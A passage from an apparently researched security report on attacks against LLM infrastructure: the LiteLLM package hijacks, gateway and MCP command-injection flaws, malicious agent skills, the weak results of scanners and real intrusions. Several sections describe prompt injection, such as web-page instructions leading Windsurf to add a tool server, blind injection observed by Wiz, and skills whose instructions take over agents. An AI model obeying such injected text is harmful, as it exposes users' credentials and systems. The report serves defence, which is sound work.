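PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI received the reports and blocked the packages. It also rules out the two shorter estimates. PyPI received its first report at 11:58 at the earliest, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes after that report, so it can't have blocked the package at 11:25.

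The download counts also fit the longer period. LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of those installations fetch the newest version. At that rate, the malicious versions would be downloaded between 103,000 and 129,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. If PyPI and FutureSearch counted downloads the same way, about 60% came after 11:25. A company that checked only the first 46 minutes could therefore have missed most of its infected machines.

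The gap between PyPI's figure and the time in NHS Digital's alert is harder to explain, but it matters less. A search for affected machines should cover a wider window than either source gives. LiteLLM's developers tell users to check installations up to 16:00 UTC, by which time they and PyPI had deleted the packages. Later installations may also be affected, because a company's own package cache can keep supplying a version after PyPI has removed it.

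Download counts don't measure how many companies were compromised, because automated build systems often install the same package many times a day, while one infected machine could hold credentials for an entire organization. FutureSearch counts 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 through pip, the standard Python installer, and treats each as a separate environment in which the malware ran. That figure is better read as an upper limit on pip installations that ran the malware, since some downloads may have been made by mirrors or scanners that never ran it.

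Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. These links show that the archive contained data related to the companies, but not that the attackers got into their systems.

Whether a user received a malicious version depended largely on how precisely their software specified LiteLLM's version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Most of these set only a minimum version, so the installer could choose the newest one. Developers often do this to receive fixes, and it also keeps their package compatible with others.

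A lock file can protect an application by recording the exact version of every component it uses, but it protects only that application. If the insurer installs someone else's plugin without a lock file, the installer chooses a version of LiteLLM using the plugin's looser version requirements. According to LiteLLM, users of its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were safe in March because the image specified exact versions of its components.

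### The second hijack, in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release system. They separated its steps and, according to PyPI, adopted Trusted Publishers, which replaces the long-lived PyPI token with short-lived credentials that PyPI gives only to an approved release process. FutureSearch had argued that this feature would have prevented the attack, because the attackers would have needed control of the project's GitHub workflow as well as a stolen token.

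In October 2026, an attacker did get control of that workflow. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarizes the project's own analysis. On May 27, someone published a configuration file that contained the master key for an experimental LiteLLM service. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On October 10, the attacker used it to enter the service, which held a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner. The service needed the token only to propose code changes, but the token gave full access to every LiteLLM repository.

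The attacker then obtained similar tokens from two engineers. Earlier that week, the developers had relaxed a rule that required approval from an account tied to a particular device, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On October 21, the attacker met this requirement by using one stolen token to start the release of version 1.107.0 and another to approve it.

This analysis replaced an explanation that Help Net Security had reported the day before. LiteLLM had suspected a recently patched vulnerability and believed the attacker had taken the tokens from the service's logs. That theory was wrong about how the attacker got in, but the risk of tokens ending up in logs is real. LiteLLM had seen cases in which the coding assistant Claude Code placed a user's GitHub token in a response, and a gateway that logged responses could store the token unintentionally.

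Pinning to a known version would still have protected users in October, but the official Docker images no longer protected them automatically. According to Help Net Security, several images with general tags such as "latest" contained the malicious version from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. The PyPI version was available for a little under two hours, and The Vanguard USA cites a count of about 49,000 downloads. Like 1.82.8, the malicious version ran whenever Python started. It also tried to read provider credentials from the gateway's database, so an attacker could steal keys that weren't stored in a file.

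The one visible sign of tampering was in the Docker image's build record, which named the source as Berri-AI/litellm, with a hyphen that the real BerriAI/litellm repository doesn't have. A person would easily miss the difference, but an automated check of the source could have rejected the image.

### Flaws in the gateway itself

A company that installs an authentic copy of LiteLLM still has to control who can use it, especially as an administrator. Administrators can register a tool server that the gateway starts locally, so anyone who gains administrator access can run code on the gateway's machine. The developers consider this a feature and haven't removed it (The Hacker News, 2026).

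CVE-2026-42271 gave a similar ability to people who weren't supposed to have it. LiteLLM lets users preview a tool server before adding it. The preview tested the server by starting its program, but LiteLLM didn't properly limit who could request a preview. The Hacker News reports that attackers exploited the flaw and that CISA added it to its KEV catalog in June 2026. A general weakness of this design is that a preview seems harmless but has to run the program.

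CVE-2026-59822 came from how LiteLLM handled two kinds of login. Users normally log in to the gateway with a LiteLLM key, but some tool servers have their own login system, and LiteLLM can pass a token through to them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, a request with a made-up token could fail LiteLLM's key check and still trigger this second route. LiteLLM then replaced the failed login with an empty user identity and let the request continue to the tools.

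At the insurer, this could let an outsider reach the payment tool if staff had connected it through the gateway. The tool's server would refuse the token if it verified it, but might make the payment if it relied on LiteLLM to check users. Version 1.84.0 fixed the flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) rates 8.8 out of 10 for severity. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes attackers exploiting LiteLLM on Wiz's decoy servers and, in some cases, trying to collect credentials.

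In October 2026, the security company Check Point described two more flaws that required an account, but not an administrator's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* describes the first, CVE-2026-35029, as a missing permission check on the gateway's configuration. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that even a user with read-only access could exploit it. That user could replace the administrator's login with their own or make the gateway download and run code.

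The second, CVE-2026-59823, was an SSRF flaw like the one in MLflow's webhooks, but this one could expose the company's provider key. A gateway attaches that key when it forwards a request to a model, so a user who could change the destination to their own server would receive it. They could then use the company's account with that provider directly, bypassing the gateway and its logs.

LiteLLM 1.83.9 fixed both flaws. It probably came out months before Check Point published its findings, since the current version by October was already 1.106.2. A company that updated regularly would already have been safe, although anyone who had stolen a provider key before the update could keep using it until the company replaced it.

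### Gateways left open to the internet

Attackers can get into some gateways without exploiting a flaw. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers exposed to the internet and found that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key. Expert Insights attributes these results to an analysis that Wiz published on September 9, after presenting it at the DEF CON security conference.

That total includes 191 servers with no authentication, which would accept any key. The other 103, or 3.4% of the sample, had a login but apparently still used the default key. An update can't detect whether an administrator has chosen a new key, and Wiz says that when it published its analysis, two common methods of installing LiteLLM still supplied the default.

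Anyone with the master key could probably have taken over most of these 294 gateways using only their normal functions. Some may have been tests or decoys with no valuable keys. The scan covered only servers on the public internet. Gateways inside company networks may have the same settings, and an intruder already inside the network could reach them.

### Which flaws recur in LLM software

The flaws in Langflow and LiteLLM are mostly familiar ones, such as missing login checks and functions that run untrusted code. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a larger group of projects in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026). They searched GitHub's public security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to LLMs and found 295, covering 133 software packages. They examined each package and judged that 35 of the advisories concerned software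 unrelated to LLMs.

To compare the flaws, they used the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of programming mistakes. The most common types across all 295 advisories were:

| Type of flaw | Times listed |
|---|---|
| Code injection, where a program runs code supplied by an attacker | 24 |
| Command injection, general type | 22 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects, as with pickle files | 22 |
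| Command injection into the operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 18 |

One advisory can list several types of flaw, so these figures don't add up to the number of advisories. Several of these flaws also appeared in the MLOps platforms. No single type dominates. The advisories listed 99 types in total, and code injection appeared in at most 8% of the advisories.

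Shifat and colleagues conclude that LLM software hasn't produced a new class of programming flaw. This is reasonable, but their method relies on existing categories, which makes a new class hard to find. If a model follows a malicious instruction and then runs a command, the advisory may list only command injection, which describes the code that failed but not how the attacker reached it.

To capture this missing part, two researchers independently classified a random sample of 100 of the 260 advisories that concerned LLM software or tools often used with it. They used a list of ten LLM risks from OWASP, which publishes security guidance. They assigned 44 advisories to supply chain risk, 20 to excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) and 18 to prompt injection. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

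OWASP's supply chain category covers weaknesses in any outside model, tool or software component that an application uses, so it includes ordinary library bugs as well as deliberate attacks like the LiteLLM hijacks. The 44% figure therefore doesn't mean that attackers had tampered with 44% of the packages.

Of the 100 advisories, 37 involved more than one risk. In seven, an attacker could influence a prompt, the application failed to check the model's answer, and the model had enough authority to cause harm. Fixing any one of these problems might have stopped the attack. A missing login check in a workflow builder is simpler to exploit, because the attacker can run code without manipulating the model.

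Updating promptly won't solve every case, because about a fifth of the advisories had no fix when Shifat and colleagues collected their data. Until a fix arrived, users of that software had to restrict access to it, turn off the affected function or accept the risk.

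## Entry through plugins and tool servers

A plugin or tool server connects a language model to other systems, so it usually holds the logins for them. In March 2024, the security company Salt Security reported that ChatGPT didn't check whether a user had started a plugin's installation, so an attacker could send someone a link that installed a plugin tied to the attacker's account. The company also reported that a framework that handled logins for several plugins didn't verify who was making a request, so an attacker could pose as a victim and read the victim's private code on GitHub.

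OpenAI soon replaced plugins with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure and share. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) cites a survey of 755,297 custom GPTs that found policy violations, such as privacy leaks, in 2,051 of them (0.3%). Custom GPTs run on a provider's servers, whereas many newer extensions run on the user's computer with the user's permissions.

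### How an application finds, starts and calls a tool server

Many LLM applications now reach their tools through MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe thousands of tool servers written by outside developers, six registries that list them, and applications that use them, such as the code editors Cursor and Windsurf. Suppose the insurer wants its assistant to look up the price of car parts. The process is as follows:

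1. A developer finds a suitable tool server in a registry or marketplace.
2. The developer adds it to the application's configuration. For a remote server, the entry contains a web address. For a local one, it contains a command that starts a program.
3. The application contacts the address or runs the command. It exchanges messages with a local server over standard input and output (STDIO), the text channels that every program has.
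4. The application asks the server for its list of tools and gives their names and descriptions to the model.
5. When the model requests a price, the application sends the name of the part to the server. The server looks it up, often by logging in to a database with its own credentials, and returns the answer.

An attacker can publish a malicious server in a marketplace, control the command that starts a local server, or exploit a weak connection between a legitimate server and its database. A misleading tool description instead influences the model's decisions.

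A local tool can access far more than its job requires. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalTool* that the tool inherits the file access of the agent, the LLM application that decides which tools to use. It can therefore read the agent's stored memory, documents and credentials, but it receives the user's prompt only if the agent passes it on. The insurer's price tool would receive only the name of a car part, yet it could read the logins stored on the same machine.

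### Commands that run before the check

In November 2025, researchers at OX Security began to examine how applications start local tool servers, and they published their results in April 2026. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they started with GPT Researcher, a research assistant that let users enter the command to start their own tool server. The host ran any command a user entered, even if it had nothing to do with a tool server. The application showed an error only after the command had finished.

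The researchers first suspected LangChain, whose software GPT Researcher used to connect to tools. They then traced the behavior to Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to add MCP to an application. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the SDKs run whatever command they receive and only afterwards check whether a tool server has started.

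Starting a local program requires running a command. This becomes a security problem when an attacker can choose the command, and OX Security found four classes of flaw that allowed this.

The simplest entry point was a settings page that passed a user's input straight to the SDK. On Langflow, a visitor could obtain a session token without logging in and use it to add a local server. The researchers found more than 915 Langflow servers on the public internet. They reported the flaw on January 11, 2026, and Langflow's maintainers acknowledged it on March 18. The settings page of the agent platform Letta offered only remote connections, but its server also accepted local ones, so the researchers could change the connection type in a request and run commands on Letta's production machines.

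Other developers knew of the risk but added incomplete filters. Flowise, another workflow builder, allowed only certain programs to start. Some of those programs can start other programs, so OX Security bypassed the filter in one step.

The third class affected coding assistants that can edit their own configuration. In Windsurf, instructions from a web page could make the assistant add a local server, which then started without the user's approval. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a "zero-click" attack, but the user first has to copy a prompt from the attacker's page. The last class used marketplaces to distribute a malicious server.

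The study's table of CVEs covers ten products:

| Product | CVE | Who or what could supply the command | Status at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | A user of the settings page | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A logged-in user | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | A visitor without a login | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | A visitor without a login | Reported |
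| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | A logged-in user, but anyone could register | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | A visitor without a login | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | A visitor without a login | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | A user who got around the list of allowed programs | Warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Instructions that reached the coding assistant | Reported |
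| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Someone who changed the connection type in a request | Patched |

OX Security rates Upsonic's flaw as high severity and the other nine as critical. It counts ten CVEs, but its table lists the same CVE number for Bisheng and Jaaz, so it contains only nine distinct CVEs. The Russian security magazine Xakep mentions CVE-2026-40933, which isn't in the table and may be the tenth.

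The headline figures are harder to interpret. OX Security says the affected software has more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 servers open to the internet, and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in total. The download count includes applications that use a fixed command outsiders can't change, which aren't exposed to command injection. The six live services on which the researchers ran their own commands are better evidence because they belonged to companies with paying customers.

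### Whose permission counts

Anthropic told the researchers that it didn't consider this a valid vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. LangChain also called the behavior expected. According to Xakep, Anthropic updated its security policy a week after the first report to advise developers to use STDIO adapters with caution. ITPro reports that the policy makes developers responsible for securing their own code.

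The security blog flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collected similar replies from other companies. Cursor said that its users have to approve edits to the configuration. Google called the problem in its Gemini command-line tool a known issue and planned no near-term fix.

OX Security answered that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix a danger in an official SDK they trust. It proposed that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from those. As a weaker alternative, the SDK could refuse arbitrary commands unless a developer turned on a setting whose name warned of the danger.

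Whether Anthropic's condition holds depends on who owns the machine and who approves the command:

| Deployment | Who chooses the command | Does the machine's owner approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Application with a command fixed in its code | The company's own developers | Yes |
| Code editor that shows each change and waits, as Cursor says it does | The user, or the assistant on the user's behalf | Yes, though the user may not understand the change |
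| Windsurf, as tested | Whoever wrote the instructions on the web page | No |
| Hosted service with customer accounts, such as Letta | Any customer | No |
| Langflow server open to visitors | Anyone who can reach it | No |
| Local server installed from a marketplace | Whoever published the listing | Yes, but with only the listing to go by |

Anthropic's reply describes someone who runs an application on their own computer and reads its approval prompts. It doesn't fit a hosted service, where the attacker is the user and will approve a command that runs on someone else's machine.

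Anthropic is therefore right about the SDK's basic function but wrong to treat user permission as a general safeguard. OX Security also overstates the benefit of its fix when it says that one change to the SDK would protect every project built on it. One of its proposals is a list of allowed programs, but the researchers bypassed such a list in Flowise. A list of complete commands, including their arguments, would have stopped that attack, but it would also prevent users from adding new servers, which some of these pages are meant to let them do. Neither kind of list would help against a malicious server that a user installs from a marketplace, because the command that starts it is ordinary.

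### The connection behind the server

A tool server that starts safely can still expose the systems it connects to. MCP leaves developers to decide how a server checks its callers, where it stores credentials and how much it may do in the database. In 2026, the cloud and security company Akamai presented a review of these choices in about 300 official MCP servers. Its researchers looked for weaknesses with an AI-assisted automated tool and described flaws in the servers for three database products.

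The server for Apache Doris, a database for fast analysis, verified the caller's login token, assigned a clearance level and inspected each query before running it. But it didn't check the database name that came with the query, and it put that name in front of the query text. An attacker could therefore put database commands in the name, and the inspection missed them because it covered only the first part of the text. This is SQL injection, a decades-old type of flaw in which a program treats data as part of a database command.

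CVE-2025-66335 let an attacker with access to an application connected to the Doris server run any command on the database. In an LLM pipeline, the model often fills in the values sent to the server, so an attacker might also exploit the flaw with text that misleads the model. The flaw affects versions up to 0.6. Akamai contacted Apache on November 27, 2025, and a patch followed on December 30.

The server that StarTree maintains for Apache Pinot required no login when an operator made it available over a network. It checked only that a query began with "SELECT", the command for reading data, so anyone who could connect could read any table. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Akamai says the flaw could lead to a complete takeover of the database, but its description explains only how an outsider could run queries that read data.

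StarTree added a login option two weeks after Akamai first contacted the company, but operators have to turn it on. The weak query check is still in the code, so a logged-in user or someone with a stolen login could exploit it.

Alibaba's server for its RDS database service let anyone who could reach it use a search tool without logging in. The tool searched a retrieval index of table descriptions, which can reveal the names and structure of a company's tables (CVE-2026-9680). An intruder could use these details to work out where customer data is stored, though they don't include the data itself. Alibaba decided not to fix the flaw. Akamai then reported it to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle vulnerability reports.

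Akamai presents the three products, out of 300, as examples of a wider problem. It gives no total for servers with weak checks, and an automated search can miss flaws, so three in 300 shouldn't be read as a failure rate. The review does show that an official listing is little evidence that a server handles its database carefully. At the insurer, a similar gap could let an outsider read customers' claims.

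Developers sometimes dismiss such reports because they never meant the server to be reachable over a network. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* quotes maintainers of other tool servers replying that their tools are "meant to be local". Pinot's server shows why that answer is weak, since one setting was enough to open it to every machine that could connect.

### Malicious listings in marketplaces and skill registries

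To test the marketplaces, OX Security submitted a harmless tool server whose behavior proved it could run commands. Nine of the 11 marketplaces accepted it, including some with hundreds of thousands of visitors a month. The experiment tested only whether marketplaces would block such an entry, not how many people would have installed a malicious version or how soon someone would have reported it.

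Attackers have already published malicious skills, a newer type of extension. A skill is a folder with written instructions for an agent and, often, scripts for it to run. Anthropic introduced the format in its coding assistant Claude Code in October 2025. Like local tool servers, a skill's scripts run with the user's permissions. Its instructions can change how the agent behaves even if the folder contains no code.

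Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys, and observed suspicious behavior in 762 cases, such as a skill sending the fake keys to an outside address. Two researchers reviewed these cases by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

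The 157 confirmed malicious skills make up 0.16% of the collection, or about one skill in 627. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each container stopped after 60 seconds. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, published 54.1% of the confirmed cases. Some malicious skills stole credentials, often by downloading and running outside code, while others mainly used instructions to take control of the agent. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

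Malicious skills made up a much larger share of ClawHub, another registry. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that, in March 2026, Cisco said a campaign called ClawHavoc had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, about 20% of the registry. These figures imply a registry of roughly 4,000 skills, small enough for one campaign to account for a large share. So neither 0.16% nor 20% is a general rate of malicious skills. A company needs to know about the registry it uses, including when it was last cleaned up.

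*MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) contained instructions for the user or agent to first install another, supposedly required component, which carried out the actual attack. Most of these skills came from a few large campaigns, so the percentage reflects those attackers' preferences and may change as others arrive.

Theft is the main purpose of the malicious skills that researchers have confirmed, but some could also manipulate what an application does. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) analyzes 82 skills with a harmless description and a hidden function, and classes 34 of them as malicious installers. Another skill sent an agent's financial queries, including the stocks a user asked about and any session tokens, through a server the attacker controlled. Whoever runs such a server can read the queries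 and may be able to change the answers.

### What scanners miss and what they wrongly flag

Registries are now too large to review every submission by hand. SkillsMP, one of the two registries in Liu's study, listed 73,193 skills in January 2026 and later passed 934,000, according to Hu and colleagues. The obvious alternative is automated scanning, and *MalTool* tested six scanners.

Hu and colleagues used coding models to write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 harmful behaviors, such as stealing files or deleting records. They also added malicious code to 5,727 real tools, which still worked normally. For comparison, they left 4,846 other real tools from 1,147 code repositories unchanged. The commercial models they tried could produce a working malicious tool for one to three cents.

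VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, while Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in code. The other three scanners use a language model to examine tools for LLM agents. Each missed share in the table is an average over the 13 behaviors, and each false alarm figure is the share of repositories with harmless tools that the scanner flagged.

| Scanner | Missed: newly written malicious tools | Missed: real tools with added malicious code | False alarms | Accuracy |
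|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% | 30.7% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% | 75.2% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% | 42.2% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% | 41.1% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% | 44.7% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% | 37.5% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% | 81.4% |

The combined scanner, which flags a tool if any of the six scanners does, is less accurate than a program that flags everything, even though it seems to perform best. Such a program would be about 86% accurate because about 86% of the test samples were malicious. The combined scanner's low miss rate for real tools with added code is also misleading, because it flagged two thirds of the harmless repositories too. To check that these were false alarms, two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools and found no clearly malicious behavior.

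Malicious tools are much rarer in a real registry than in the test, so false alarms matter more. Suppose the scanners had the same false alarm rates on Liu's 98,380 skills as in the test, and missed malicious skills as often as they missed real tools with added code. If the 157 confirmed cases were the only malicious skills, the combined scanner would find about 145 of them and raise some 64,000 false alarms. Cisco's scanner would raise only about 600 false alarms, but it would find just 58 of the malicious skills. This is a rough illustration, because skills differ from the Python tools in the test, but a registry would struggle to act on either result.

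Scanners had particular trouble detecting tools that tamper with an agent's data. One of the 13 behaviors was to insert a false record into a database, which stood in for the agent's memory or knowledge base. The Cisco and AntGroup scanners missed all 100 of the newly written tools that did this, and Tencent's missed 75. These tools are hard to detect because legitimate tools also add records to databases, and the code alone doesn't show whether a record is true. At the insurer, such a tool could pass the check and add invented precedents to the retrieval index.

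Scanners built for skills have a similar trade-off. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, one scanner found only 8.7% of the malicious skills, while another found 84% but wrongly flagged 2,542 harmless ones. Liu and colleagues got far better results by running the skills and watching what they did, but two people also had to review hundreds of cases.

*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's own safeguards stop many malicious skills but not all. Researchers often propose other defenses without testing them against the attacks they are meant to prevent. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack, but only 278 of these (42%) included a direct assessment.

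Even a perfect malware scanner would not remove all of the risk. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) discusses a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 skill versions. The conclusion was that a skill with harmless content can still be dangerous if it gives an agent too much authority. For example, an honest developer might write a payment tool for the insurer that accepts any amount and any recipient. A scanner would be right to classify it as harmless, but an intruder who gained control of the assistant could use the tool to empty the account.

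## What intruders have done with access, and what else they could change

Intruders who get into LLM infrastructure have mostly stolen keys, mined cryptocurrency and left themselves a way to return. Some could probably have changed how an application answers, because their access went beyond reading.

### Three intrusions that Microsoft investigated

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intrusions into a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow server and a Kestra server. RAGFlow processes documents and retrieves passages from them for a model, and Kestra runs automated workflows. Microsoft's evidence came largely from records of the programs, file changes and network connections on the affected machines. Gund and Maniath do not name an attacker.

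The LiteLLM intruder probably got in through the tool server preview described earlier, combined with a second flaw that removed the need for a login. The intruder then took these steps:

1. They read the provider keys, the master key and the database login from the gateway's settings and sent them to an outside address.
2. They prepared the machine for mining cryptocurrency and removed the scheduled jobs of competing miners.
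3. They used the database login to copy the gateway's tables of models and virtual keys.
4. They added their own key to a service account so that they could log in again.

The third step matters most for manipulation. The gateway writes to this database, so the intruder could probably write to it too with the stolen login. Since LiteLLM can load its settings from the database at every refresh, the intruder might have been able to redirect requests from one model to another. Gund and Maniath report only that the intruder copied data.

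In the RAGFlow case, the intruder altered the application's start-up code so that a hidden program loaded with it. Whenever someone added or changed a model provider, the program copied the key, model name and address and sent them out. It suppressed its own errors, so RAGFlow kept working normally. The change could survive a restart as long as the altered files remained. Code running inside the application could probably also alter the passages RAGFlow retrieves, but this intruder used it to steal keys.

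On Kestra, the intruder got past the login and created a workflow that ran commands. They used it to install a cryptocurrency miner and to read the settings of other programs on the same machine, which can include cloud keys and database passwords. The analysis mentions no change to existing workflows.

Microsoft couldn't tell from its records which RAGFlow function had let the intruder run code, because the relevant functions all ran inside one process. An intruder who edited a prompt through an application's ordinary settings page might be just as hard to see.

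### What attackers did on decoy servers

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* draws on honeypots running LiteLLM, Langflow and other AI software, so its results show what attackers try, not how many companies they have compromised.

One attacker used LiteLLM's preview to install a cryptocurrency miner. The attacker's program also sent the reply LiteLLM expects from a working tool server, so that the preview's test would appear to succeed. It returned the output of its commands in the description of a nonexistent tool. The attacker used that description to extract data, not to influence a model.

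The master key wasn't in a file, but other intruders knew LiteLLM well enough to read it from the running program's memory. They also queried the gateway to find out which model was behind it. Wiz says this helps an attacker decide whether to steal the provider key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on.

Wiz observed what it calls blind prompt injection on LangChain, Flowise and two other products. An attacker sends an agent instructions to run a command but can't see the result, so the command contacts an address the attacker monitors. Successful sessions ended with a cryptominer. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, but reconstructed a likely one from the commands that ran and from public examples. The evidence that the commands ran is good, but the evidence that a malicious prompt made a model run them is weaker. In either case, the attacker supplied input and did not change the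 operator's stored instructions.

Wiz also mentions the ransomware group Qilin, but credits outside researchers with linking it to the LiteLLM flaws.

Interest in MCP seems to have grown since the security company GreyNoise set up decoy MCP servers and found no attacks specific to the protocol (mbgsec, 2025, *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots*). GreyNoise's experiment isn't directly comparable to Wiz's, though, because Wiz ran a popular gateway with known flaws in its MCP functions.

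Some attackers want to use the model or sell access to it. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation that found exposed models and MCP servers, tested them and sold access. The security company Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers used hijacked AI services to run their own agents against other targets. These attackers have a reason to leave the owner's prompts alone, since strange answers might lead the owner to investigate and cut off their access.

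### Credential theft on Langflow servers

Attackers who exploited Langflow's public workflows looked for settings files and databases, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. Both are likely places to find credentials. VulnCheck's *Pwning the AI Stack* describes a longer intrusion into one of the company's decoys, a real but deliberately vulnerable copy of Langflow. Over two weeks, the attacker installed a credential collector, traffic-relay tools and remote-access software.

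In June 2026, Sysdig watched one operator attack a Langflow server through two flaws. The first let them run code. The second, CVE-2026-55255, let a logged-in user run another user's workflow with the credentials stored in it. The operator listed the available workflows and ran them with the input "leak api keys" to try to extract secrets from them, but didn't rewrite them.

Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that Sysdig judged the operator to be opportunistic and financially motivated. On a server with a single owner, the second flaw added nothing because the operator could already do more by running code. It would matter more on a shared service that sandboxes each customer's code separately, where an attacker could use it to run another customer's workflow without escaping their own sandbox.

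Other attackers had no apparent interest in credentials. Cashdollar (2026), in *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets*, found attackers using an older Langflow flaw to install software that floods other systems with traffic. They wanted the server's computing power and network connection, which any exposed machine could have provided.

### MuddyWater's reported use of Langflow

MuddyWater, also called Boggy Serpens, is a cyberespionage group that targets diplomats and critical infrastructure. Unit 42's *Boggy Serpens Threat Assessment* says the group is attributed to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security.

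*Extensive MuddyWater-Like Attack Campaign Against Middle Eastern Critical Infrastructure Detailed* summarizes the security company Oasis Security's analysis of one campaign. The attackers scanned more than 12,000 systems, then broke into selected targets in Egypt, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and India. They used five recently disclosed flaws, including CVE-2025-34291, the Langflow flaw that lets attackers use an employee's login. The summary calls their tactics "consistent with" MuddyWater's, which is a weaker claim than saying MuddyWater was responsible.

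Ctrl-Alt-Intel's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) names the group directly. According to SOC Prime's *MuddyWater Exposed*, the researchers worked from files on an attacker's server in the Netherlands. The campaign Oasis Security analyzed also used control servers there, so the two investigations may rely on some of the same evidence.

*The Water Is So Muddy That You Can't See Clearly* (k3yp0d, 2026) reports a two-way connection between MuddyWater and what appears to be a criminal operation, based partly on data the researcher can't publish. This is another reason to be careful about who was responsible, because if the two share tools, finding one on a server doesn't show which of them put it there.

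CrowdSec began detecting attacks through the same Langflow flaw on January 23, 2026, but it couldn't identify the attackers from its data either. The malicious requests come from tricked employees' browsers, so CrowdSec saw the victims' internet addresses. It also couldn't confirm the scale of the attacks.

Even if MuddyWater did use the flaw, this wouldn't show that the group was interested in manipulating models. The other four flaws were in a web framework, a mail server, a workflow automation tool and remote-management software. The operators seem to have used whatever exposed software would let them in.

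### Writable prompts in McKinsey's Lilli

The case of Lilli, the internal assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey, concerns manipulation, but the intruders were testers. On February 28, 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, directed its AI agent at Lilli. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent found 22 functions that required no login. One was open to SQL injection because it handled the values in a request safely but not the field names.

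CodeWall claims that within two hours its agent could read and write the entire production database, which also held Lilli's system prompts, and that an attacker could have rewritten those prompts with a single command. It doesn't say that its agent did so, and it describes the test as limited to what was needed to confirm each flaw and its impact. The case is therefore evidence only that an outsider could probably have changed the prompts.

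Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but the scale unproven. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files but doesn't make clear whether its agent retrieved or only counted them. CodeWall also has a commercial interest in a dramatic result.

The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that McKinsey fixed the problem within a day. Kiledjian cites McKinsey's statement to The Register that an investigation had found no evidence that the researcher or any unauthorized party accessed client data or confidential information. As quoted, the statement doesn't address whether anyone had changed a prompt before CodeWall arrived.

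CodeWall also says that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian rightly calls this too absolute, because a company may log changes to its database or keep earlier versions of its prompts. If it does neither, staff may be able to detect the change only from the assistant's behavior.

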